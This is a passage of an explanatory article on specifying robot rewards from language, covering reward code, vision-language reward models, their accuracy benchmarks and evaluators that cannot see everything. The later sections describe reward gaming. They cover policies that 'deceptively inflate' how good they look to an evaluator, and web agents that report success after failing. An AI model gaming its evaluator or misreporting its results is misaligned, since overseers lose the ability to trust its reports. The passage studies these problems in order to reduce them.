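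Claude Sonnet 4.5 then proposes a change, criticizes the proposal in light of the earlier attempts, and decides which program to revise and how. Because the tree keeps old programs, the search can return to a partly successful one if later changes make the results worse.

Sadikoglu and colleagues compared ROOT with five other methods on seven simulated tasks, and ROOT came first or second on all of them. For a robot dog told to canter, a three-beat running gait, ROOT's policy scored 70.5% on a measure of correct footfalls, Text2Reward's 67.8% and Eureka's 0.8%. ROOT did worse than Text2Reward at making a four-legged robot crawl sideways like a crab, scoring 47.7% against 65.2%. People judged three of the tasks and preferred ROOT's behaviour in 51% to 63% of comparisons, a fairly modest advantage.

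Removing parts of the system made a larger difference. On three tasks, average accuracy fell from 51.2% to 10.7% when the language model could not see earlier attempts, and to 1.9% when it also lost the descriptions of the videos. The researchers measured variation by running each chosen policy three times, not by repeating the search, so luck in the search could account for some of these gaps.

The video descriptions also have weaknesses. In the final evaluation, a separate panel of models rated one competing method's trot 3.94 out of 5, although the gait scored 0.0% on a measure that combined footfalls with speed, smoothness and staying upright. Video feedback can help a search improve, but it can't replace a check based on measurements.

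### Finding weights by comparing outcomes

A person who doesn't know what `W_FORCE` should be may still know which of two outcomes is better. Someone who meant the limit to be strict would prefer a drawer left open after a 15-newton push to one closed with 30 newtons. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, from September 2026, uses such comparisons to set the weights. Its method, EARS, produces a reward without running any policies.

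In the first stage, one language model plays a person with a stake in the task and another plays a facilitator. They discuss which features might matter, discard those they can't measure with the available variables, and write a Python function for each remaining one. They also estimate each feature's highest and lowest possible total over a whole attempt.

The second stage invents attempts by drawing random totals from these ranges. An invented attempt at the cup task might consist of a closed drawer, a cup inside it and a certain amount of excess force. The method offers pairs of invented attempts that differ in at most two features, and a language model picks the better one according to the written description of the task. To get the reward for a step, the method multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

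$$\hat r(s,a,s')=\sum_i \hat w_i\,\phi_i(s,a,s').$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $\phi_i$ is the $i$-th feature and $\hat w_i$ is its weight. The method looks for weights consistent with the choices made so far.

The method selects each new pair to be as informative as possible. If the choices are free of noise, the candidates are all the sets of weights that fit the choices so far. For each pair, the method computes the lowest and highest value of $\sum_i w_i(\Phi_{1,i}-\Phi_{2,i})$ among the candidates, where $\Phi_{1,i}$ and $\Phi_{2,i}$ are the two attempts' totals for feature $i$. If these values have opposite signs, some candidates favour the first attempt and others the second. The method selects the pair on which the candidates differ most in this way.

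The researchers tested EARS in simulations of pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic. Each simulation had two known reward functions to recover. To compare a generated reward with the known one, they used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a measure that *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced. It takes a set of rollouts, also called trajectories, and compares how two rewards rank them. It is based on a standard rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b:

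$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_1)(C+D+T_2)}}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs of rollouts that the two rewards rank in the same order, and $D$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $T_1$ is the number of pairs tied only under the first reward, and $T_2$ is the number tied only under the second. A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no overall agreement, and −1 means one ranking reverses the other. Without ties, a coefficient of 0.85 means the rewards order 92.5% of pairs the same way, and 0.27 means they do so for 63.5%.

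The main comparison was with direct prompting, in which a language model writes the reward program directly from a description. Both methods used Gemini 3. The realistic description resembles what a careful person might write. A language model wrote the detailed description from the code of the true reward and included the exact trade-offs. The table gives the average coefficient over three runs for four of the six objectives.

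| Objective | Direct, realistic | EARS, realistic | Direct, detailed | EARS, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin: lowest health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: low cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Pandemic: few critical cases, light and stable rules | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Traffic: highest average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

On the first insulin objective, direct prompting scored 0.16 with no description of the objective. Even the detailed description made no clear difference, given how much the runs varied. But on the traffic objective in the table, the score rose from 0.67 with no description to 1.00 with the detailed one.

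This is probably because average speed is easy to write as code once someone has named it. The insulin objective depends on a particular curve relating blood sugar to risk, which the detailed description mentioned without giving its formula. EARS did much better on that objective, perhaps because judging which of two patients is worse off doesn't require the formula.

The other two objectives were harder. One traffic objective balanced speed against keeping a safe distance. With the realistic description, EARS scored close to zero and direct prompting scored 0.27. With the detailed description, EARS scored 0.20 and direct prompting 0.17. The remaining pandemic objective added a penalty for tightening rules when infections were low. With the detailed description, EARS scored 0.32 and direct prompting no more than 0.14. None of these rewards looks good enough to train on, and the traffic result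 is especially relevant to robots because it involves a safety margin.

The coefficient also has limits. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used it to filter rewards for a racing game and found that it reliably predicted people's preferences between trained agents only after the researchers collected enough comparisons. This is less of a concern for EARS, whose evaluation used 500 rollouts and therefore almost 125,000 pairs. But those rollouts came from policies learning from the true reward. A policy trained on a flawed reward may find strange behaviour that none of the 500 rollouts contains, and the EARS researchers did not train policies on the generated rewards to check for this.

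EARS needs many more language model calls than direct prompting, since each comparison takes a majority vote of three. People have not yet made these comparisons and may find some confusing, because an invented attempt can be physically impossible.

### When code is a good choice

Code has an advantage over other kinds of reward because people can read it. When Xie and colleagues examined why one generated door-opening program beat the experts' version, they found that it left out the final stage, in which the robot steadies the door. Judged by success rate alone, the program would have looked like a pure improvement. A reader can also see that a program has no force term, which is much harder to establish about a neural network.

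Reward code also takes little compute to run and is easy to test. Once written, the program computes a reward in a few arithmetic operations, whereas a language model used as the evaluator has to be queried throughout training. Before training, a designer can feed the program invented states, such as a cup beside the drawer or a push of 25 newtons, and check each reward. These tests would catch a missing term or a wrong sign. They would not show that the weights produce the right behaviour, as the sticky drawer illustrates, so the designer should also compare the total rewards for whole attempts.

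All of these checks assume that the variables are accurate. A program can be readable, well tested and correct, and still reward a robot for a cup that isn't in the drawer because the value of `cup_pos` was wrong. Code is therefore a good choice when the simulator or a dependable sensor supplies the values the sentence refers to. On a physical robot with a force sensor, code suits the 20-newton limit better than the cup's position, because the sensor keeps working after the drawer has closed.

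## How can a model score a robot's behaviour from camera images?

A physical robot usually has a camera but lacks many of the variables that reward code needs, so a visual reward model scores the images instead. The methods below are roughly in the order researchers developed them, starting with a simple measure of how well an image matches a sentence.

### Matching an image to a sentence

CLIP, the model of images and text mentioned earlier, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a long list of numbers and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. Training on captioned pictures makes the two lists point in similar directions when the caption fits. The reward for an observation $o_t$ and an instruction $\ell$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

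$$r_t=\frac{E_I(o_t)\cdot E_L(\ell)}{\lVert E_I(o_t)\rVert\,\lVert E_L(\ell)\rVert}.$$

Here $E_I$ is the image network and $E_L$ is the text network. The result is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The text network processes the instruction only once, so each new reward takes a single pass through the image network.

Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022), in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, tested a similar score, using only the numerator of this formula. For the text "inverted pendulum", the score rose as a simulated pendulum approached the upright position, and a policy could learn from it. For "yellow object close to a blue object", the score rose as the objects came together but dropped in the image where they were closest. CLIP recognized the objects but not how they were arranged, and policies trained on this score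 failed at pushing, stacking and placing.

The researchers therefore used CLIP only to locate objects and wrote rules to describe how they were arranged. They computed which pixels contributed most to CLIP's match with a phrase such as "red block", and took the strongest point as the block's position. The rules turned these positions into captions, for example by describing one object as "on the right of" another if its horizontal coordinate was larger. A new model trained on the captioned images gave rewards about as useful as those based on the true positions on three simulated tasks.

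Some of the rules need extra cameras. "Behind" requires a side view, and "inside of" requires a camera tilted 45 degrees downwards. An object counts as inside another when their centres nearly coincide in the tilted camera's image. A cup held above a drawer, on the line between the camera and the drawer's centre, would also count as inside the drawer.

Body poses suit image matching better, because a single picture shows everything that matters about a pose. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated humanoid to kneel, do the splits, sit in a lotus position and stand with raised arms. They described each task in one sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and did not have to tune the wording. They also compared several sizes of CLIP model and found that larger ones gave significantly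 better rewards. The cup instruction involves a spatial relation, an order of events and a force, so success with poses is little evidence that image matching would work for it.

### Asking which image is better

RL-VLM-F (2024) has a vision-language model choose which of two images better fits the instruction, then trains a separate model on those choices to score individual images. According to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), models can usually compare two alternatives more reliably than assign an absolute score.

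The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability of preferring image $a$ to image $b$ as

$$\Pr(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r(b)-r(a)}}.$$

If a model prefers a nearly closed drawer to a half-open one in three comparisons out of four, the fitted scores differ by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, so comparisons alone can't establish what score counts as finished. A designer who wants the robot to stop at that point has to set the threshold some other way. Comparisons also can't show whether there is a cup inside a closed drawer, because the pictures look the same either way.

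### Asking how far along the task is

Another approach is to ask the model what percentage of the task is complete in each frame of a video. If the model receives the frames in order, it can give plausible answers by steadily raising the percentage, whatever the pictures show. Generative Value Learning (GVL) avoids this by shuffling the frames first, as Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robometer*.

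To test the answers, researchers put the frames of a successful video back in order and check whether the percentages rise with time. The measure is called value-order correlation:

$$\mathrm{VOC}=\operatorname{corr}\big((\hat p_1,\dots,\hat p_T),\,(1,\dots,T)\big),$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the estimate for frame $t$. A value of 1 means the estimates rise in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation to time. When Liang and colleagues ran GVL with GPT-5 mini on successful videos from unfamiliar scenes, it scored only 0.21.

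Value-order correlation assumes that a successful attempt makes steady progress. If a robot drops a cup halfway and picks it up again, a correct estimate should fall and then recover, which lowers the correlation. More recent prompts allow for such reversals. The prompt in *D&amp;A* (2026) states that a robot can reverse its progress, and includes instructions for the model to define the finished scene before giving any percentages.

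The designer also has to decide how to pay for progress. Paying the percentage itself at every step can reward a robot for stalling. At 90% complete, 50 steps of hovering earn a total of 45 before discounting, whereas finishing the task and ending the episode earns 1 more. Paying only the change from one step to the next removes this incentive, because the changes add up to the overall progress:

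$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat p_t-\hat p_{t-1})=\hat p_T-\hat p_0.$$

The robot then gains nothing by hovering, as long as the estimates stay constant. If they fluctuate, a policy can still gain discounted reward from the timing of the fluctuations.

### Training a model to give rewards

All these methods can use a general-purpose model as it is. Since 2025, several groups have instead trained models specifically to score robots. Their main difficulty is data, because most large collections of robot videos contain successful demonstrations, and training a model only on successes does not teach it to recognise failure.

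In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turned videos of successful attempts into examples of failure in two ways. The first was to keep the video and change the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial progress on "place pepper in the shelf", because the robot moved the pepper, but none on "clean the pot on the stove". The second was to keep the instruction and cut the video short. They also added RoboArena, a collection of real attempts, many of them failures, that people had already scored.

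Each of the 54,135 examples in the full set has a score from 1 to 5. A 1 means no relevant change, a 3 means good progress with a major requirement missed, a 4 means one minor requirement missed, and a 5 means complete success. On the benchmark described below, the smaller of the two RoboReward models had an average error of 0.845 points when trained with the made-up failures and 1.450 without them.

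Lee and colleagues first tested in simulation whether this kind of score was a good choice. They trained models to predict either success or progress from videos of three manipulation tasks, then used the predictions to improve policies that had already learned from demonstrations. Learned progress scores worked nearly as well as the simulator's true success signal, and much better than learned success labels. One likely reason is that a wrong success label turns a 0 into a 1, while errors in progress scores are more often small. Dividing progress into five levels did no noticeable harm, and people find five levels easier to apply consistently than a continuous scale.

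They also took versions of the progress model from different stages of its training, measured each one's accuracy on new videos, and trained policies with each. The correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.83. This supports testing reward models on recorded videos, which takes far less work than training a policy every time. But the comparison covered only one family of models and three tasks, and a quite different model with the same average accuracy could make errors that are easier to exploit. *CriticHack* (2026) studies how visual rewards hold up when a policy optimizes them.

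### How accurate the scores are

RoboRewardBench, the test portion of the dataset, contains 2,831 episodes from real robots, each checked by a person. Lee and colleagues ran 22 models on it and measured the mean absolute error,

$$\mathrm{MAE}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\hat r_i-r_i|,$$

which is the average distance between the predicted score and the correct one. If the five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2. Four of the 22 models did worse than that. The table gives a selection, with a separate column for the RoboArena episodes.

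| Model | All episodes | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

RoboReward 8B is Qwen3-VL 8B with extra training, so the difference between those two rows shows the effect of that training. The training improved accuracy, but an average error of two thirds of a point is still large when 4 means almost done and 5 means done. RoboReward 8B's error also varied a lot between sets of videos. It was 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.39 on videos of two arms handling a towel.

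GPT-5 mini's second place is somewhat suspect because Lee and colleagues also used that model to analyse the videos, plan the altered instructions and reject examples whose scores it judged wrong. People then checked the test examples, but they could see GPT-5 mini's reasoning as they did so. On RoboArena, where the scores came from human evaluators, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B.

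The benchmark also scores only the final state, so a robot that slams the drawer shut with 40 newtons of force and one that closes it gently would both deserve a 5 under its rubric.

Some of the errors are basic. Google DeepMind trained Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on robot data and intended it to estimate progress well. In one video the gripper missed a drawer's handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave the attempt 5 out of 5. When prompted to describe the video, it generated an account in which the fingers closed around the handle and the arm dragged the box. It gave a 2 to another attempt, in which the drawer did open. It also gave a 5 to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it in the air above. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model uses partial evidence of an action to fill in how such an action usually goes.

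The general-purpose models in this comparison all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. Lee and colleagues also trained a physical robot arm using RoboReward 8B and got better results than with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

### Learning from failures without scores

Robometer can learn from failed attempts that nobody has scored. For each frame of a video, the model estimates progress and the probability that the task is complete, using only that frame and earlier ones, so it can run while the robot is working. When it receives two videos, it also predicts which one carries out the instruction better. Training minimizes the sum of three losses:

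$$L=L_{\text{prog}}+L_{\text{succ}}+L_{\text{pref}}.$$

For a demonstration of $T$ frames, the progress target at frame $t$ is $t/T$. This is easy to compute but crude. If a robot spends the first half of a video reaching for a cup, the target reaches 50% before the robot has touched anything.

A failed attempt has no progress target, since nobody knows how far it got, but it can still serve as the worse video in a comparison with a successful one. Liang and colleagues added pairs in which one video shows a different task from the instruction or has a part that runs backwards. The reversed clips have falling progress targets, which teaches the model that a robot can undo its work. In one example, Robometer's estimate rose as a robot carried a marker towards a pen holder and fell sharply when the robot dropped it, while RoboReward's estimate stayed high.

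The training set, RBM-1M, contains over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, as well as videos of people. Liang and colleagues tested versions of the model on scenes that were not in the training set. They measured value-order correlation on successful videos, and used a Kendall rank correlation to check whether final scores correctly ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task.

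| Version of Robometer | Value-order correlation | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress estimates only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The ability to rank attempts doubled, while value-order correlation hardly changed. A reward has to distinguish good attempts from bad ones, so a high value-order correlation is weak evidence by itself that a model will provide a good reward. RoboReward 8B scored 0.88 on value-order correlation but only 0.47 on ranking. Robometer scored 0.55 on ranking when trained on RoboReward's data, so its advantage does not come only from more videos.

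### Rewording the instruction

Two people may describe the same task differently, but the reward should not depend on their wording. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested this with 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 checked paraphrases, about nine for each recording. Each paraphrase replaced words, changed the grammar, or restated the relation between the action and its goal.

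Changing only the wording could substantially change a model's progress score for the same video, and could even change its verdict from failure to success. This affected both proprietary and open models, and the effect grew as the paraphrases moved further from the original. Neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced it. Models trained specifically for rewards, on scores tied to actual recordings, were much less affected by wording.

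Stability under paraphrase is only useful if the model still responds to differences in meaning. "Put the cup in the drawer" and "put the cup on the drawer" differ by one short word but need different rewards. A model that ignored the instruction would be perfectly stable under paraphrase, and some weak models in the grid-world tests were stable because they always gave the same answer. RoboReward's altered instructions train a model to respond to such differences. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, in *reWordBench*, instead trained reward models that score text to give paraphrases similar scores. On one difficult set of chat examples, this roughly halved the drop in performance caused by altered inputs. A robot's reward model probably needs both kinds of training.

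Before training starts, a designer can score a few recorded attempts with several wordings of the instruction. If the scores for the same attempt differ, the wording is affecting the reward in ways the designer did not intend.

### Moving to an unfamiliar laboratory

Every dataset in RoboRewardBench also supplied videos for training RoboReward. The test instructions were new to the model, but the robots and rooms had often appeared in its training videos. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) measured what happens when the robots and rooms are new.

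RoboJev takes an instruction, ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera, and returns a probability that the robot succeeded. To build it, Chen further trained a general vision-language model on 52,598 robot episodes. Of these, 1,388 came from the same physical set-up as one of the tests, which used a low-cost arm called the SO-101.

The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes the model accepts and the share of failures it rejects. Random guessing would score 50%. The withheld tasks are two SO-101 tasks absent from the robot training, and the unseen domains are eight combinations of laboratory, robot and camera.

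| Model | SO-101, all tests | SO-101, withheld tasks | Unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 92.5% | 78.2% |
| Same model before robot training | 88.1% | 91.3% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 96.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 96.3% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 92.5% | 73.9% |

The extra training helped only on the familiar robot. On the unseen domains, the original model did about as well as RoboJev or slightly better. The GPT and Claude models' scores dropped by a similar amount, but the comparison is not strict because those models received only four frames. At 78% accuracy, more than one verdict in five is wrong, averaged over successes and failures.

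RoboJev's probabilities also became less reliable. The average gap between its predicted probability and the actual success rate was about 3 percentage points on the SO-101 and 15 on the unseen domains, where it often underestimated success. A designer who chose a cut-off for one robot would need to choose it again for the next, using labelled attempts by that robot.

The case for specialized reward models looks weaker in Chen's results than in those of Lee and colleagues or Liang and colleagues. Robometer's balanced accuracy was only 59.8% on the same unseen domains, which came from its developers' own test collection. This was partly because Chen's fixed cut-off of 0.5 suited its scores badly. Robometer still ranked attempts fairly well, scoring a random success above a random failure about 82% of the time. It may therefore be usable as a graded reward where its yes-or-no verdicts are not.

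If you are training one robot in one kitchen, labelled attempts from that setting can improve a reward model considerably, but they can't show that the model is reliable in a different kitchen.

### Exact distance, force and hidden objects

More training data can correct many of these mistakes, but it can't restore information that the images never contained.

How well a model can judge distance depends partly on image resolution. RoboJev's software shrinks each image to about 288 pixels on its shorter side. If that side covers a metre of the scene, each pixel covers about 3.5 millimetres, and a drawer that has stopped five millimetres short differs from a closed one by less than two pixels. The gap also barely shows from directly in front, because the drawer moves along the camera's line of sight. Adding more views and the position of each camera can help. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model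 Era* (2026) lists a system from September 2026, AnyviewMeter, that adds both to a reward model. A cheap position sensor on the drawer would measure the gap more directly.

Camera images do not show force. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer has no direct access to contact forces or to how secure a grasp is, and may miss failures caused by either until something visible happens. That is too late to enforce a limit of 20 newtons, since the first visible sign of excess force may be a cracked drawer front. Chen warns that neither high confidence nor a low average error makes RoboJev a safety monitor.

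The FailBench benchmark showed a similar weakness in assembly tasks, according to a machine-written summary in Le Fil Robotique's *RoboJev* (2026). Models judged attempts almost perfectly when success depended on an object visibly moving. Their balanced accuracy fell below 60% on assembly with a lot of physical contact, and they tended to assume success when the images were ambiguous.

Even people struggle to judge a robot's success when objects are hidden. Chen included 200 videos that hobbyists and researchers had shared online, and the person labelling them could not judge 65 of them as a success or failure. RoboJev's 93.3% accuracy on this collection was measured only on the other 135. During training, an evaluator also has to return a reward for unclear attempts.

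Earlier frames can help when the last one is uninformative, such as when a cup has disappeared into a drawer. On the unseen domains, RoboJev ranked a random success above a random failure 89% of the time with ten frames and 78% with only the last frame. But ten frames spread over a 30-second attempt are more than three seconds apart. A cup can tip over the back of the drawer between two frames, which would show only the cup going in and the drawer closing.

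## What goes wrong when the evaluator cannot see everything that matters?

A picture of a closed drawer doesn't show whether there is a cup inside. Training can make such gaps more harmful by pushing a policy towards situations where the information is missing.

### Why better wording can't fill the gap

Let $f(o,\ell)$ be the reward that an evaluator computes from its observations $o$ of an attempt and the instruction $\ell$. Suppose that two attempts, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, produce the same observations, so that $O(\tau_1)=O(\tau_2)$. Then

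$$f(O(\tau_1),\ell)=f(O(\tau_2),\ell)\quad\text{for every instruction }\ell.$$

This holds whether the evaluator is a program, a vision-language model or a person. If the cup is in the drawer after $\tau_1$ and behind the cabinet after $\tau_2$, the correct rewards are 1 and 0. Giving both attempts the same reward $x$ between those values makes it too low by $1-x$ for the success and too high by $x$ for the failure. These errors add up to 1, so changing the wording can only shift error from one attempt to the other. The same is true of pushes of 15 and 40 newtons that look identical on video.

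The observations here include every frame of each attempt, so an evaluator that keeps track of past events can tell the attempts apart if any earlier frame differs.

Better wording does help when the images differ. Gumbsch and colleagues had a vision-language model rewrite the instruction for a reward model, using a few demonstrations as a test. They kept the version with the highest score on

$$\text{TNR}+0.01\,\text{TPR},$$

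where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the reward model rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. This reduced false approvals and improved the trained policies. But suppose that every finished clip has an identical unfinished twin. A model that accepts a share $a$ of the finished clips then also accepts a share $a$ of the unfinished ones, and its score is $1-0.99a$. The best instruction by this measure is one that makes the model reject everything.

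### A closed drawer with unknown contents

Two hypothetical policies attempt the cup task. Policy A puts the cup in the drawer and closes it in 80% of attempts. In the rest, it drops the cup in plain view and leaves the drawer open. Policy B puts the cup in the drawer in 50% of attempts and loses it behind the cabinet in the rest, but it always closes the drawer. The table gives the average reward per attempt.

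| Evaluator | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Sees inside the drawer | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Treats a closed drawer as success | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pays 0.5 for any closed drawer | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Uses each policy's true success rate | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Treating a closed drawer as success makes the worse policy look better. Being suspicious of every closed drawer doesn't fix this, as the third row shows. If the evaluator gives a reward of $q$ for a closed drawer and $v$ for a visible failure, A averages $0.8q+0.2v$ and B averages $q$. A scores higher only if $v$ is greater than $q$, and a policy could then score even higher by dropping the cup on the floor every time.

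The correct belief about a closed drawer depends on which policy closed it. If policy A closed it, the cup is certainly inside, so the evaluator should give a reward of 1. If policy B closed it, the chance that the cup is inside is 50%, so the same picture should get 0.5. Lang and colleagues show that, in general, if an ideal Bayesian evaluator knows the policy and how the environment behaves, the average reward it gives equals the true average reward.

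They call this case unrealistic, and it would be very hard to arrange in training. The policy changes with every update, so the evaluator would need the success rate of each new version, which is what it was supposed to measure. Even a correct average would give B little guidance, because B's successes and failures would all earn 0.5 and the learning algorithm couldn't identify the movements that lose the cup.

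The example also shows a weakness in testing an evaluator on recordings. The rule "closed means success" is right on every recording of A, so a designer could reasonably adopt it, train against it and end up with B.

### Inflated results and costly displays

Lang and colleagues prove a general result about such incentives for human evaluators who compare attempts. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average return of policy $\pi$, and let $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ be its average return as estimated by an evaluator who sees only observations. For each attempt, the evaluator may overestimate or underestimate the return. With $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ as the average sizes of these errors,

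$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi).$$

Ordinary training on the evaluator's choices favours the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which that policy can go wrong compared with the truly best one:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy increases overestimation and looks better to the evaluator.
- *Overjustification* means that the policy reduces underestimation but achieves a lower true return.

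Their theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. If the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the former must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation because the former has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ but a lower $J$ than the latter, so it must have more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

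Policy B is a case of deceptive inflation, although the definition does not require an intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with an assistant that installs a software package. A successful installation normally produces no message, and the user would rather not read a long log. But if the user tends to assume that no message means the assistant skipped the job, training favours producing the log anyway. A robot with a sceptical evaluator might likewise leave the drawer ajar to keep the cup in view, and so fail to follow the instruction.

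The size of the evaluator's error also limits how bad the chosen policy can be. An inferior policy can look best only if errors in its favour make up for its lower true return (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*). B's true return is 0.3 lower than A's, but the evaluator overestimates B's return by 0.5.

### Learning what the evaluator wants

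The theorem assumes that the learning algorithm takes the evaluator's choices at face value. Lang and colleagues also ask what an algorithm could learn if it had an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs. Even with unlimited comparisons, it could narrow down the true return function $G$ only to functions of the form

$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,\qquad G'\in\ker \mathbf B\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma.$$

Here $c$ is a constant that does not affect which policy is best. The matrix $\mathbf B$ holds the evaluator's beliefs, and $\ker\mathbf B$ contains the changes in return that average to zero under those beliefs for every observation. The set $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$ contains the return functions formed by summing rewards for individual states. If the only $G'$ in both sets is zero, comparisons determine the return function up to the constant $c$.

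Suppose, for example, that the reward depends only on the final state and is $x$ if the drawer is closed with the cup inside, $y$ if it is closed without the cup, and 0 if the attempt visibly fails. If the evaluator always gives a closed drawer a 50% chance of containing the cup, its comparisons determine only $0.5x+0.5y$. The correct values, $x=1$ and $y=0$, then fit the data no better than $x=0$ and $y=1$. If a clearer view in some attempts raises the evaluator's belief to 90%, its comparisons also determine $0.9x+0.1y$, and the two equations together determine $x$ and $y$.

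Lang and colleagues compared ordinary training with training that accounts for the evaluator's beliefs in four small simulated cases with an artificial evaluator. Ordinary training never found the best policy, while the alternative found it in three cases. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because their theory left the return ambiguous in that case. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return.

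People don't form probabilities over every possible sequence of states, so a full belief matrix is impractical. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) instead describe beliefs in terms of features that matter to the evaluator, such as "the cup is put away". The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across observations to cover every combination of features that can occur. Their work is theoretical, but they suggest large pretrained models might eventually supply the belief models.

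When ambiguity remains, most methods pick one of the rewards that fit the data and treat it as correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose preparing for the worst case instead. If $\mathcal R$ is the set of rewards that fit and $L(r,z)$ is the loss from choosing option $z$ when $r$ is the true reward, their method selects

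$$z^*=\arg\min_z\max_{r\in\mathcal R}L(r,z).$$

The worst-case loss that remains is useful in itself, because a large value warns the designer to collect more feedback before using the result.

These methods help less with language-specified rewards than they may seem to, because they recover what a person values, and the cup instruction already states most of that. The evaluator still lacks the cup's location. In Lang and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm could apply the recovered reward to the full state, which a physical robot's camera doesn't provide.

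### Rewards that exist but go unobserved

An evaluator in Lang and colleagues' model always gives some judgement, even if it amounts to a guess. A monitored Markov decision process, or Mon-MDP, also allows for no reward to be visible. The environment still produces a true reward $r_t$ at every step, but a separate process called the monitor determines what the agent receives:

$$\hat r_t\sim M(\,\cdot\mid r_t,\,m_t,\,b_t).$$

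Here $\hat r_t$ is what the agent receives, $m_t$ is the monitor's state, such as on or off, $b_t$ is an action that affects that state, and $M$ gives the probability of each value of $\hat r_t$. That value is either a number or $\bot$, which means "unobservable". *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) contrasts this with a POMDP, which hides part of the state instead of the reward.

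The symbol $\bot$ means that the agent does not receive the reward, which is different from receiving a reward of zero. The aim is still to maximize the true reward, including the part the agent never receives. In the drawer task, replacing $\bot$ with 0 would discourage the robot from closing the drawer, and replacing it with 1 would favour policy B.

Missing rewards also undermine a standard method of exploration, in which the agent assumes that an option is good until evidence shows otherwise. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can collect a large coin or a small one that is nearer but worth less. It sees what the coins are worth only after pressing a button that turns on monitoring, and pressing the button gains it nothing directly. Until it does so, both coins keep the same optimistic value, so the agent keeps taking the nearer one. A robot might similarly have to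 reopen the drawer to learn which way of placing the cup works.

If the agent can never observe a reward, exploration cannot reveal it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) therefore uses a weaker goal for such cases, minimax-optimality, which means doing as well as possible if the hidden rewards take their worst possible values.

The framework is useful for thinking about evaluators that can signal when they lack the information to assign a reward. Visual reward models often don't signal this. When Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks for a drawer that had stayed shut, the policy would have received an ordinary score with no sign of an error.

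### Evidence from agents that use computers

Much of the best evidence on this problem comes from software agents that work by clicking and typing, because researchers can inspect the computer afterwards. A screenshot may show an edited document but not whether the agent saved it.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared the verdicts of 12 language-model judges with expert labels for 1,302 attempts at web tasks. Most judges received the agent's actions and reasoning, plus a screenshot or text version of the final page. None reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the attempts that each judge approved had failed. Hand-written rules reached 83.8% precision but recognized only 55.9% of the successful attempts.

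Some of these mistakes had nothing to do with hidden information. One judge approved an agent that was told to buy cereal but only put it in the shopping cart. In another case, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter but reported success, and the judge accepted the report. The judges used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the exact figures are out of date.

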